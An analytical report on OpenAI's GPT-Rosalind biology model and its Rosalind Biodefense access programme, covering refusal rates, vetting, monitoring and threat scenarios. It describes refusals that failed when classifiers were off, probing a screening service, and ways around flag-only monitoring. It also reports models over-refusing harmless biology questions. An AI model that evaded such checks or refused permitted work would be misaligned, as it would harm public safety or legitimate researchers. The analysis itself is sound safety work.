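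SecureBio has since begun repeating the test regularly. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7 percent a week later, after Anthropic apparently adjusted its filters. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered between 97 and 99 percent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam answered 97.2 percent and the comparison models answered between 97.7 and 100 percent.

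How much a defender gains from trusted access therefore depends heavily on which model they would otherwise use. Someone who relies on Claude Opus 5.5 for biology has good reason to be frustrated. But GPT-5.5, like some other models, answered nearly all the harmless questions, so a defender with such questions could switch to it without applying for trusted access.

Even a low refusal rate can be a nuisance in long projects. If a model refuses 2 percent of harmless requests and the refusals are independent, a fifty-step job has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one refusal. A person can rephrase the request and carry on, but software running overnight may stop. This should happen less often with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 because it runs without real-time filters.

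GPT-5.5's behaviour on the two restricted tiers is less clear. It refused 67.2 percent of those prompts in May 2026 and 52.3 percent in July. OpenAI's public model had therefore become more permissive, which reduces what a vetted team gains from GPT-Rosalind. But the July figure, about 208 refusals among 398 prompts, combines both tiers, so it doesn't show how much verified researchers would gain in the middle one. They would gain nothing there if all 208 refusals were in the most dangerous tier, but they might gain a lot if GPT-5.5 refused all 149 of the middle prompts and only 59 of the most dangerous.

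The June system card contains no refusal rates for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 either. OpenAI describes fewer refusals as a central difference between the models, but the card reports only differences in skill. OpenAI could fill this gap with little effort by running BioTIER on both models and publishing a separate refusal rate for each tier.

BioTIER is also a limited measure of help, because Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model supplied what the user asked for without checking whether the answer was correct. The most permissive of the 52 models answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and anyone can download its weights. A defender who cared only about avoiding refusals could use that model, but would get worse science. GPT-Rosalind can offer strong biology and few refusals together, but neither LifeSciBench nor BioTIER tests that combination.

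### What the partners want to do with it

The launch statements mostly described plans, and in November OpenAI's product page still had no measured results from the partners. But the test results give some idea of which projects GPT-Rosalind suits best.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity wants to use GPT-Rosalind in software that screens DNA orders and writes threat assessments. The model looks promising for writing the assessments, because it improved most at explaining evidence and handling uncertainty, but less so for reading the sequences, given its low scores on tasks with files. Fourth Eon could use specialised software to analyse the sequence and GPT-Rosalind to explain the findings to a human reviewer.

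Refusals probably matter more to Fourth Eon than to the other partners. Fourth Eon builds screening systems, so it has to think about how people might try to get past them, and Marshall and colleagues put detailed questions on that subject in the most dangerous tier. GPT-Rosalind still refuses malicious requests, and it is not yet clear how well the model can distinguish them from a screening company's legitimate questions.

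Lawrence Livermore wants help choosing which candidate drugs and other countermeasures to make and test. One of OpenAI's risk tests is close to this task. The model gets five similar proteins that AlphaFold 2, a standard program, rates as likely to bind to a target. Only one actually binds, but the model is not told how many do. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 succeeded 3.1 percent of the time even with four attempts. OpenAI considers this reassuring because the level of concern is 50 percent, but it is also disappointing for anyone who hoped to save laboratory time. Livermore also has simulations and its own data, so it may do better than the test suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra also had difficulty choosing between compounds, earning only about half the marks for it on the November chemistry test.

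The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has a similar problem with sorting enzyme variants. GPT-Rosalind could write analysis code and run specialised programs inside the laboratory's protein-engineering platform instead of judging the variants itself. That is a sensible use, but GPT-5.5 may be able to do much of it, since Jiao said that OpenAI's standard workflows run well with the public model.

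CEPI, the vaccine funder, may be the best match for GPT-Rosalind. Developing a vaccine involves much reading, comparing evidence and planning trials, and GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on connecting laboratory evidence with patients was about 21 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Its slightly lower virology score is a minor drawback. CEPI also has a clear measure of success, the number of days to a usable vaccine.

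The best-documented use of GPT-Rosalind outside the programme was impressively fast, but its speed doesn't establish its benefit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Nearly 2,000 copies of the model analysed the effects of disabling 1,947 genes, using data from about 7.7 million cells. The explanations they proposed still need laboratory tests. If most turn out to be wrong, the scientists will have gained little beyond a long list of experiments. It would also help to know how many good leads GPT-5.5 would have found in the same data.

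### What a fair trial would look like

OpenAI accepts that strong performance on the LifeSciBench benchmark is not "a direct measure of downstream research impact" and says the next step is to study models in live research. A biodefense study could use random assignment and blind judging, as the Active Site trial did.

The comparison should be with the best public model available at the time. Comparing GPT-Rosalind with no AI at all would credit it with everything GPT-6.2 Astra can already do. A good trial would also separate skill from refusals by testing both models under both kinds of safeguard. Suppose screening teams write threat assessments, and independent experts judge what share are good enough to act on. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

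| | Public safeguards | Trusted-access safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General model | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-Rosalind | 43% | 55% |

In this example, relaxing the safeguards adds 12 points and the specialised model adds 3. A trial that compared only the general model under public safeguards with GPT-Rosalind under trusted access would show a 15-point gain, and OpenAI might wrongly attribute most of it to the specialised training. OpenAI could help defenders almost as much here by offering them the general model with fewer refusals.

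Each partner would need its own measure of success. For Livermore, it could be the share of chosen candidates that work in the laboratory. For an early-warning team, it could be how many days sooner the team spots past outbreaks in old data. The tests also need to penalize false alarms. Suppose a DNA manufacturer receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous. Its software catches nine of the ten but also flags 1,000 harmless orders. GPT-Rosalind might help to catch the tenth, reduce the false alarms or speed up each review. The trial has to report dangerous orders caught, false alarms and review time together, because flagging every order would also catch the tenth.

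The programme has too few partners to assign whole organisations at random, but each team could randomly assign individual tasks to GPT-Rosalind or the public model, with the same time and budget for both. The people judging the results should not know which model was used, although the team would. An outside evaluator could choose the tasks and publish the success rates while keeping the dangerous details private.

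Such a trial could detect a large benefit fairly easily. If 20 percent of candidate molecules normally work, and GPT-Rosalind raises this to 30 percent, a trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level) needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

candidates for each model. This assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently; related molecules would require a larger trial. Detecting a rise from 20 to 22 percent, which is closer to the gains in chemistry and genomics in the system card, would take about 6,500 for each. Few laboratories could make and test that many, so a trial of realistic size could find a benefit large enough to change how defenders work but would probably miss a small one.

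## Whether access can be kept to defenders

Much of the benefit vetted teams get from GPT-Rosalind comes from OpenAI removing protections that it keeps on its public models. An attacker who got into the programme would benefit from this too, so the programme's safety depends on how well OpenAI vets users and how closely it monitors them afterwards.

### From application to revocation

An organisation applies through a member with authority to represent it. According to OpenAI's help page, this person verifies the organisation, describes the research and explains the intended use. If the application succeeds, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms and authorise activation. The applicant doesn't have to be an administrator, so at a large institute two people will usually be involved, which would make it hard for one employee to get the model without anyone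 else knowing. At a start-up, the same person may do both jobs.

In its June system card, OpenAI says it looks for applicants with a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use, good governance, and the ability to control who uses the model. It also verifies the business of every non-government applicant and runs compliance screening, which in most industries means checking names against sanctions lists and similar records. Government teams go through a separate process. The card does not give the number of applicants OpenAI has turned away, so it is hard to tell how demanding the review is in practice.

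Approval covers a stated purpose and particular people. The customer must restrict GPT-Rosalind to authorised users with a legitimate need and give each of them only the access their job requires (the principle of least privilege). An administrator at a large company would normally switch the model off for everyone, then on for one group.

This is easy to get wrong because permissions are cumulative. If one of an employee's roles allows GPT-Rosalind and another forbids it, the employee can use it. An administrator who gave the wrong role to a whole department could open the model to everyone in it, and OpenAI tells customers to check every role a person holds. One group's approval also doesn't automatically cover the rest of its institution. A chemist with a university email address, for instance, isn't entitled to use the model just because the virology laboratory next door has access.

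Once people are using the model, OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, hacking, unauthorised access and use outside the approved purpose. It relies on automated classifiers, patterns in account or organisation behaviour, information from the customer and, "where available", review by specialists. How much it can see depends on the customer's set-up. Some businesses arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data, and government laboratories have good reasons to want the same. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not include that arrangement, but if a customer obtained it separately, reviewers would probably have much less to read.

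If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, add monitoring, narrow the user's access, demand better security or revoke access. Running the model on its own computers makes revocation possible, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but revoking access doesn't take back answers the user has already read.

### Flagging instead of blocking

With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI relies on vetting and on the model's own refusal of malicious requests, and uses classifiers only to flag activity for later review. How much protection is lost by not blocking answers in real time depends on the classifiers' accuracy. Suppose an attacker sends 20 harmful requests in an afternoon and the model refuses none of them. A classifier that recognises 90 percent of such requests would stop about 18 if it could block answers, but if it can only flag requests, the attacker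 gets all 20 answers. A classifier that recognises 10 percent would stop only about two, so little protection is lost by not letting it block. It would still have an 88 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 20 requests (1 − 0.9^20), assuming that its errors are independent.

Flagging is therefore a reasonable way to catch people who misuse the model for weeks, but it works badly against someone who needs only a few answers. It should also deter a salaried scientist, who has a career to lose, more than a thief using someone else's name.

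OpenAI vets users because blocking also stops legitimate work. A classifier often can't determine from a question about a dangerous virus whether the person asking is making a vaccine. Vetting adds information about who is asking, but OpenAI collects most of it before the work begins, and people and projects change afterward.

### The Research and Discovery tiers

By November 2026, OpenAI had divided access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model with its own biological safeguards. Research is for frontier work and includes a 5.5 version and, for a limited set of approved organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery customers need a further review to move to Research. Large companies also get a two-week preview of the newest model, during which it stays off unless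 an administrator enables it for approved users.

This is a sensible refinement. A team that mostly wants help with reading and statistics no longer needs the most permissive version, so someone who steals one of its accounts gets a more restricted one.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, who are vetted more thoroughly. Airport fast lanes work similarly, with a lighter search for travellers who passed a background check. OpenAI's approach is defensible if the extra vetting is very good. But a vetting mistake does the most damage in the Research tier, because the person wrongly admitted gets both the stronger model and the lighter monitoring. OpenAI could instead have made both vetting and monitoring stricter for Research users, though that would have reduced convenience and confidentiality.

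Customers have no financial reason to choose Discovery, the safer tier. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026) reported that Discovery appeared on OpenAI's price list in October at the same rates as the existing Research model, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. An organisation that thinks it can qualify for Research may as well ask for it. A modest discount on Discovery might persuade some customers to choose it instead.

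The help page doesn't specify which tier biodefense partners use, but Fourth Eon's work on screening DNA orders would probably need Research.

OpenAI may have changed its safeguards again with GPT-Rosalind-6. In June, it wrote of "model-level boundaries", meaning the model's own trained refusals. The October safety document for GPT-Rosalind-6 instead has a section titled "model behavior and system safeguards", which may mean more automated protection around the model. A section title is weak evidence, though, and the help page's description of the tiers does not mention a return to real-time blocking for Research users.

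### A failure that another safeguard hid

The model's own refusals matter much more where OpenAI relaxes its classifiers. In autumn 2026, a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model and not GPT-Rosalind, showed that such refusals can fail without warning.

SecureBio received several versions of Astra on 26 October. In one version, OpenAI had turned off the biological classifiers but left the model's trained refusals in place. This version refused 2.1 percent of requests on one test of misuse, while earlier OpenAI models in the same condition had refused all of them. Sometimes Astra avoided the most dangerous material but still helped with the rest of the task, and SecureBio warned that a user could apply such help to something harmful.

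SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, and the one with its classifiers turned off now refused every request on the test. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November.

With the normal safeguards on, the classifiers blocked 100 percent of the same requests, so ordinary users would never have encountered the fault and anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed it. The fault would be exposed if the developer gave someone access without the classifiers.

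SecureBio notes that OpenAI might disable classifiers for trusted users and that an attacker might get past the classifiers, so the model's own refusals "remain an important layer of protection". Trusted users get GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking, so if the model fails to refuse a harmful request, its answer would reach them directly.

The Astra result doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind has this fault. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5, a much earlier model, and trained it to keep refusing malicious requests. But OpenAI also trained it to stop refusing sophisticated biology requests, and making a model more willing to help in one area could easily make it more willing in a neighbouring one. The June card reports no refusal rates that would show whether GPT-Rosalind has the fault.

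The repair is encouraging because it took a week and happened before release. But the jump from 2.1 to 100 percent makes the repair look more complete than it is, because SecureBio measured the improvement on the same test that had exposed the problem. A model might learn to refuse that kind of request and still accept a different one. Refusals can also change after release, as SecureBio found when it repeated its BioTIER test. OpenAI would get better assurance by having an outside group regularly test GPT-Rosalind in the exact configuration vetted users have.

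### An impostor

The organisational checks work best against someone who invents a company or falsely claims to represent a real organisation. An invented company has to pass business verification, and an impostor needs an account linked to the real organisation and, usually, the cooperation of an administrator there.

A real organisation with a hidden purpose is much harder to detect because it has an address, a bank account and employees with doctorates. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the people in Anthropic's five cases as scientists, at least some of whom worked at credible institutions. Confirming that their institutions existed would not have kept those scientists out. OpenAI would have needed to ask who funded the work and who else would see the results.

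Reselling is a related problem. In two of Anthropic's cases, an account or platform that looked like one customer served a dozen or more people. OpenAI forbids approved organisations to share credentials or to let outsiders use the model through a product or service. The rule doesn't make sharing impossible, but it gives OpenAI clear grounds to revoke access, and heavy traffic on unrelated subjects from a single account is relatively easy to spot.

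### A stolen account

A thief who takes over an approved user's account bypasses vetting, which OpenAI calls its primary safeguard. The remaining protections are the model's refusals and after-the-fact review.

The risk of account theft grows with the number of users. Suppose 50 organisations each have 20 approved users, and half a percent of accounts are stolen each year. That would average five stolen accounts a year, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99 percent. Most account thieves want money or computing power, so the number of dangerous thefts should be far lower. A hostile government, however, could target the one laboratory whose access it wanted.

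Access for sponsored biodefense developers needs particular care because OpenAI provides it through the API. Programs identify themselves to an API with a key, in effect a long password, and programmers sometimes publish keys by accident with their code. Someone who steals a key may not need to get past the checks that protect a person's login.

OpenAI requires customers to have strong identity management, administrator controls and a process for removing people who no longer need access. These ordinary measures work if customers carry them out. A defence laboratory probably will, but a four-person non-profit may forget to close an intern's account after the intern leaves.

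### An insider with real credentials

The hardest person to keep out is a qualified scientist at an approved laboratory who decides to do harm. According to the FBI, the United States has already had such a case.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone.

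In 2011, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the laboratory work that linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. It found the results consistent with such a link but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence or decide whether Ivins was guilty.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker would have passed every organisational check that OpenAI describes. Ivins had a legitimate mission, a credible use for dangerous material, and an employer with far stricter security than a university or start-up. In 2011, a panel of behavioural experts found that his records contained information that should have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and that the people responsible for clearances had not followed it up.

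Looking harder for insiders can harm innocent people. Before the FBI turned to Ivins, it spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same laboratory. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. A company that monitors thousands of biologists for suspicious questions will suspect some innocent ones, and it is less able than the FBI to find out the truth.

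The anthrax case is evidence about vetting rather than about how much AI helps an attacker, since an anthrax specialist would probably have learned little about anthrax from an AI model. An insider who is skilled in one field and wants to do harm in another may be more worrying today. A laboratory key gives access only to what that laboratory holds, whereas access to GPT-Rosalind covers most of biology, so it is important for OpenAI to enforce the approved purpose as well as the list of approved users.

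On the other hand, an insider who uses GPT-Rosalind may leave a written record. Unless OpenAI has agreed not to keep the data, it could see what the user asked and when. Investigators in 2001, by contrast, had to reconstruct what a scientist had been doing alone in a laboratory at night. A record won't stop a first attack by someone who doesn't care about being caught, but it could help identify the person quickly.

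OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to have "insider risk controls" but does not spell them out in the system card. Its terms are more specific for a related scheme, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models for biology. The form for that scheme covers channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties, background checks where appropriate, and a named person in charge of watching for insider threats. Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access.

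Those terms do not govern GPT-Rosalind, but they are a good indication of what OpenAI considers reasonable for a less sensitive product. Separation of duties is probably the most useful of them for biology, because an insider who needs a colleague's approval before starting a new line of work with the model has to deceive or recruit that colleague. The 24-hour rule helps less, since a customer can report only what it has noticed.

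### An honest user whose work drifts

A team might get approval to design an antibody against a virus. Once the antibody works, the scientists will want to know whether the virus could change in ways that make the antibody fail. The answer would help them develop a lasting treatment, but it would also describe a more dangerous virus. The project can move beyond its approved purpose in this way without anyone lying or changing their intentions, and no single request shows when it happened.

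OpenAI's monitoring seems better suited to this case than to the other three. The users aren't hiding anything, and the work takes weeks, which leaves time to talk with them. OpenAI acknowledges that some legitimate research will need "contextual review", and it can narrow a team's access without ending it. It also watches for changes in the approved use and in who is using the model, so a laboratory that took on a new military sponsor, for instance, might have to explain its work again.

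The outcome then depends on the reviewer. A reviewer with no training in virology may stop harmless work because it mentions a frightening disease, or allow risky work because its stated aim is medical. One project in Anthropic's report did not trigger the company's classifiers because it aimed to weaken a virus. OpenAI has ruled out dangerous gain-of-function research in its action plan for biodefense. This gives reviewers one firm rule, though scientists have argued for years about which experiments count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

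Agreeing on the stopping points in advance would be a practical improvement. The antibody team could state in its application that it will consult OpenAI and its own biosafety committee before asking the model to predict escape from the treatment. That commitment would be easier to enforce than a general promise to work responsibly.

### Who is left out

Stricter vetting keeps out more attackers but also more defenders. Because honest applicants almost certainly far outnumber dangerous ones, even a low rate of wrongful rejection turns away many honest people. The figures below are for an invented example of 1,000 applicants, five of whom mean harm.

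| Vetting | Dangerous applicants rejected | Honest applicants rejected | Dangerous applicants admitted | Honest applicants turned away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 1 | about 100 |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 0.5 on average | about 300 |

Moving from moderate to strict vetting excludes about 200 more honest applicants and lowers the expected number of dangerous applicants admitted by 0.5. That could still be worthwhile if one attacker might cause a pandemic, but not if the attacker could get nearly the same help from a public model.

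OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to American business customers in April 2026, but by 11 September eligible organisations anywhere could get it through trusted access. Rosalind Biodefense has been open to qualified applicants worldwide since its launch. But the government offer covers "select U.S. government and allied partners", and OpenAI did not define "allied" in its announcement. A health ministry in a poor country with frequent outbreaks may not qualify, even though natural epidemics often start in such places. It could still benefit indirectly through an international body such as CEPI.

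Academics outside the United States have fewer ways to get access. In October, OpenAI introduced a plan that gives university laboratories free seats, but only at American universities. A virologist in Nairobi or São Paulo would have to apply to Rosalind Biodefense with a suitable project, or work at an institution with its own business agreement.

For a small group, size is probably a larger obstacle than price. At $25 per million tokens, the output for an average task on LifeSciBench in the June system card would cost about 86 cents, and for an average Labwork Bench task about $1.13. A small group can afford that, and a sponsored one does not have to pay. But it may lack a security officer, an administrator who understands role-based permissions, and enough staff to keep duties separate.

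Liability could also discourage small groups. Under the terms for mainline models, if someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them from agreeing to this. A drug company can insure itself against these costs, but a non-profit with a small grant might reasonably decide not to apply if biodefense developers had to accept the same clause.

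OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which announced free access to its mainline models for 100,000 researchers, argues that frontier AI should benefit more than a handful of firms and wealthy laboratories. Strict security requirements for GPT-Rosalind make that harder. OpenAI has eased them somewhat for American universities, where the head of a laboratory manages access with simpler controls than a large company would use. This lets more scientists use the model but also makes it more likely that an account will be stolen or forgotten.

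OpenAI could reduce the conflict by paying for security as well as the model. For example, it could give a small screening company a managed workspace, hardware security keys and a few hours of a specialist's time.

### Products that outsiders would use

OpenAI allows approved organisations to use the GPT-Rosalind API for internal research tools, but not for "customer-facing products or external commercial applications at this time". This rule could affect biodefense developers more than other scientists.

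Defensive tools are often made for outside users. For example, if Fourth Eon's software sent each suspicious DNA order to GPT-Rosalind and showed the manufacturer the assessment, the manufacturer would be an outside customer using the model through a commercial service, which the rule, on a plain reading, forbids.

The ban on customer-facing use appears to conflict with OpenAI's stated aims. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help create "products and interventions", and on its application page it asks developers to license or distribute their results widely. Neither page sets out an exception to the ban, and the help page does not mention one for biodefense. OpenAI may have agreed separate terms with its partners privately. If so, publishing even a summary would help other developers decide whether to apply.

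The rule makes sense for safety because OpenAI vets Fourth Eon but not all of its customers, and a customer could send invented orders to a screening service to learn what it catches. Opening the model to outsiders through a product would gradually undo the vetting.

Developers can work within the rule in some cases. A team could use GPT-Rosalind to write and test a forecasting program that runs without it, then sell or give away the program. A screening company could have its own approved staff read the model's assessments and send the manufacturer a decision. The rule is most limiting where speed and volume matter, because having a person review each assessment slows every order. OpenAI could allow those products on condition that outsiders see only a fixed result, such as "ship" or "hold for review", instead of the model's own text. A hostile customer would then learn much less, although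 repeated attempts would still reveal something.

### How Anthropic and Google have handled the same problem

Anthropic has mostly adjusted the safeguards on a general model instead of offering a separate model for biology. When it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described a graded system of exemptions for vetted customers with legitimate dual-use work. An exempted biologist uses the same Claude model as everyone else, with some filters relaxed.

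This makes it simple to grant a narrow exemption or restore the full safeguards. It also leaves the model's trained refusals in place, a layer of protection that OpenAI deliberately weakened in GPT-Rosalind. But those refusals may still frustrate vetted users. Anthropic's public models refuse more harmless biology questions than most, which makes an exemption particularly valuable.

OpenAI's scheme for mainline models is closer to Anthropic's approach than GPT-Rosalind is. A developer could apply for the mainline scheme first and move to GPT-Rosalind only if the work required it.

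In February 2025, Google offered research organisations its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, through a "trusted tester" programme. Like GPT-Rosalind, the system ran on the developer's computers, so Google could withdraw access. By contrast, Google DeepMind let academic scientists request the weights of AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use from November 2024. This model predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they interact with. Scientists who download the weights can work privately and without interruption, but Google DeepMind cannot see what they do with the model or reliably take it back.

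Keeping the weights and granting access is clearly the safer of those two methods for a model that OpenAI rates as High in biology. It gives OpenAI a chance to notice and respond to a stolen account or a project that has strayed from its stated purpose. It does much less to prevent misuse by a trusted scientist who needs only a few answers, and in that case the last automatic protection is the model's refusal.

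## Whether defence can outpace attack in biology

The Rosalind Biodefense programme could fail even if OpenAI kept every attacker out, because defenders have to turn the model's help into protection before attackers get similar help elsewhere. Their chances depend partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars have debated this balance for nearly fifty years, mostly for conventional armies and nuclear missiles, and their theories fit biology only roughly.

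### Why biology may favour attackers

In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared attack and defence in biology and concluded that attackers have a distinct advantage. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five differences they identified, four of which favour attackers:

- A pathogen multiplies by itself once someone releases it, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
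- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions and go on costing money indefinitely.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, and also the time and place. Defenders have to be ready for all of them everywhere.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, while a single failure of defence could be a catastrophe.

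The remaining difference is that defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves. Rosalind Biodefense is best understood as an attempt to preserve it. The programme can do much less about the other four differences, except where it speeds up vaccines.

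Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is also pessimistic. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited", because governments would have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly, which they rarely manage. He still wants AI companies to help build better defences, including early detection, air purification, protective equipment and fast vaccines, a list similar to OpenAI's. But he expects safeguards that prevent attacks to remain the main protection until the technology improves. If he is right, OpenAI should be slower to relax safeguards in exchange for a better response.

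### Why attackers may not have it so easy

One successful attack is enough, but an attack has many steps, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. If there are five steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent (0.5^5). Defenders can therefore do a lot of good by making a single step very hard.

The same arithmetic shows why modest help from AI could matter. If a model raised the attacker's chance at each step from 50 to 60 percent, the overall chance would more than double, to about 8 percent. If the model helped with only four of the five steps, the overall chance would be about 6.5 percent. AI may not help with getting supplies from the biology industry, which Kaelber considers indispensable to an attacker.

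David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that terrorism is rare because most people don't want to do it, and that those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology. Amodei accepts this but worries that AI will supply the expertise. He thinks the best objection to his view is that a violent, unstable person may lack the patience for a months-long project, even with a model explaining every step. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", since ideologically motivated terrorists have been very patient.

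History is mildly reassuring, because biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or deadly even though the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold. However, reading genomes was never the hardest part of making a weapon, and attacks are so rare that a doubling of the risk would probably not have shown up yet.

Some defences also take away much of the attacker's advantage in choosing among 1,500 pathogens. An air filter, for example, removes airborne particles without anyone having to identify them.

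In 2022, about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins bound to its intended target, and by 2025 about half did. This saves work for anyone who designs proteins, including attackers, but Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before harms because commercial demand for new medicines is so large.

### More investment on both sides

AI could also help both sides equally by making research cheaper for everyone. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increasing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

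Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it found that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

In software, more searching for flaws helps attackers at first, but eventually defenders find nearly all of them. Biology may not reach the stage where searching favours the defender. A software company can send out a fix within days of finding a flaw, but protecting people from a virus they are vulnerable to requires developing a vaccine and getting millions of people to take it. Synthesis screening is closer to the software case, because manufacturers can update their screening programs as soon as researchers find a gap.

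The Course Correct's essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, which cites Rosalind Biodefense as an example of defensive acceleration, argues that there is no single offense-defense balance to shift. It defines the balance as the ratio of an attack's cost to the cost of defending against it. If an attack costs three times as much as the defence, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. But the ratio depends on who is attacking whom and what they want, so a defence that works against one enemy can make another more dangerous. In the essay's example, a country builds impenetrable border walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has contagious weapons that it never dared to use because the disease might have spread back across the border, and the walls remove that risk.

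The example is contrived, but the point is relevant to OpenAI's government track. Against a lone terrorist, better defences in the United States and allied countries are almost entirely good. A rival state, however, might see them as preparation for a biological attack and expand its own programme in response. The essay therefore favours "careful defensive steering" alongside diplomacy and stronger institutions. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who expects technology alone to be enough, although OpenAI's action plan also requires a lot from governments.

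The cost ratio also leaves out natural outbreaks. If a pathogen costs $300,000 and the defences cost $3 billion, the ratio is 1 to 10,000, but the same $3 billion would also buy protection against influenza and Ebola.

### What thirty days are worth

Defenders care so much about speed because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every d days, then after t days there are 2^(t/d) times as many. With a doubling time of 7 days, a delay of 30 days multiplies the cases by

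2^(30/7) ≈ 20.

If cases double every seven days, a health department that acts 30 days earlier would face about one-twentieth as many cases when it starts. A hundred days of unchecked growth would multiply the cases by 2^(100/7), or about 20,000, so ten cases would become 200,000.

These figures are very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Cases double every | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 100 days |
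| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 1,024 times | about 11 billion times |
| 7 days | 20 times | 20,000 times |
| 14 days | 4.4 times | 140 times |
| 30 days | 2 times | 10 times |

The figure of 11 billion is impossible because it exceeds the world's population. Even with a doubling time of 7 days, a single case would grow to more than that population in 33 weeks. Real outbreaks slow down much earlier because infected people meet others who have already had the disease, and because frightened people stay at home. The formula is reasonable for estimating the first weeks of an outbreak, but not its eventual size.

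It also compares cases on the day officials act, but most actions slow an outbreak without stopping it. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, and masks and closures lengthen the doubling time from 7 days to 14. If officials act on day 70, there are about 4,500 cases on day 100. If they act on day 40, there are about 1,000. Acting 30 days earlier still reduces cases on day 100 by a factor of 4.4, but that is much less than the factor of 20 found by comparing cases on the day officials act.

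### The 100 Days Mission

The best-known attempt to speed up the response is CEPI's mission to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For Covid-19, getting from the sequence of the virus to the first emergency authorisation of a vaccine took 326 days, a record for speed, according to Devex, a news outlet that covers international development.

A Covid-19 vaccine developed in 100 days would have arrived 226 days sooner, in April 2020, before most people had been exposed. The benefit would have been very large, but the outbreak formula overstates it. The formula gives about a five-billion-fold reduction in cases, which is impossible because Covid-19 could never have grown that far.

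Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, says in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the hundred-day clock "starts only once you have detected and characterized a threat". If a disease spreads unnoticed for 60 days with a doubling time of 7 days, cases will have multiplied by about 380 by the time the hundred days begin.

A reasoning model such as GPT-Rosalind could help at every stage, but much more at some than at others.

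| Stage | What a reasoning model could shorten | What would still take time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising the threat | Comparing unusual reports and genetic sequences | Collecting and testing samples |
| Designing the vaccine | Reading earlier work and comparing candidates | Very little, if scientists have prepared designs in advance |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Planning experiments and analysing results | Waiting for cells and animals to respond |
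| Making doses for trials | Solving production problems and writing records | Growing and purifying the material |
| Clinical trials | Drafting protocols and analysing data | Recruiting people, waiting for immunity and watching for side effects |
| Approval | Assembling and checking the application | Inspections and the regulator's own judgement |
| Mass production and delivery | Planning supplies and routes | Factories, raw materials and people to give injections |

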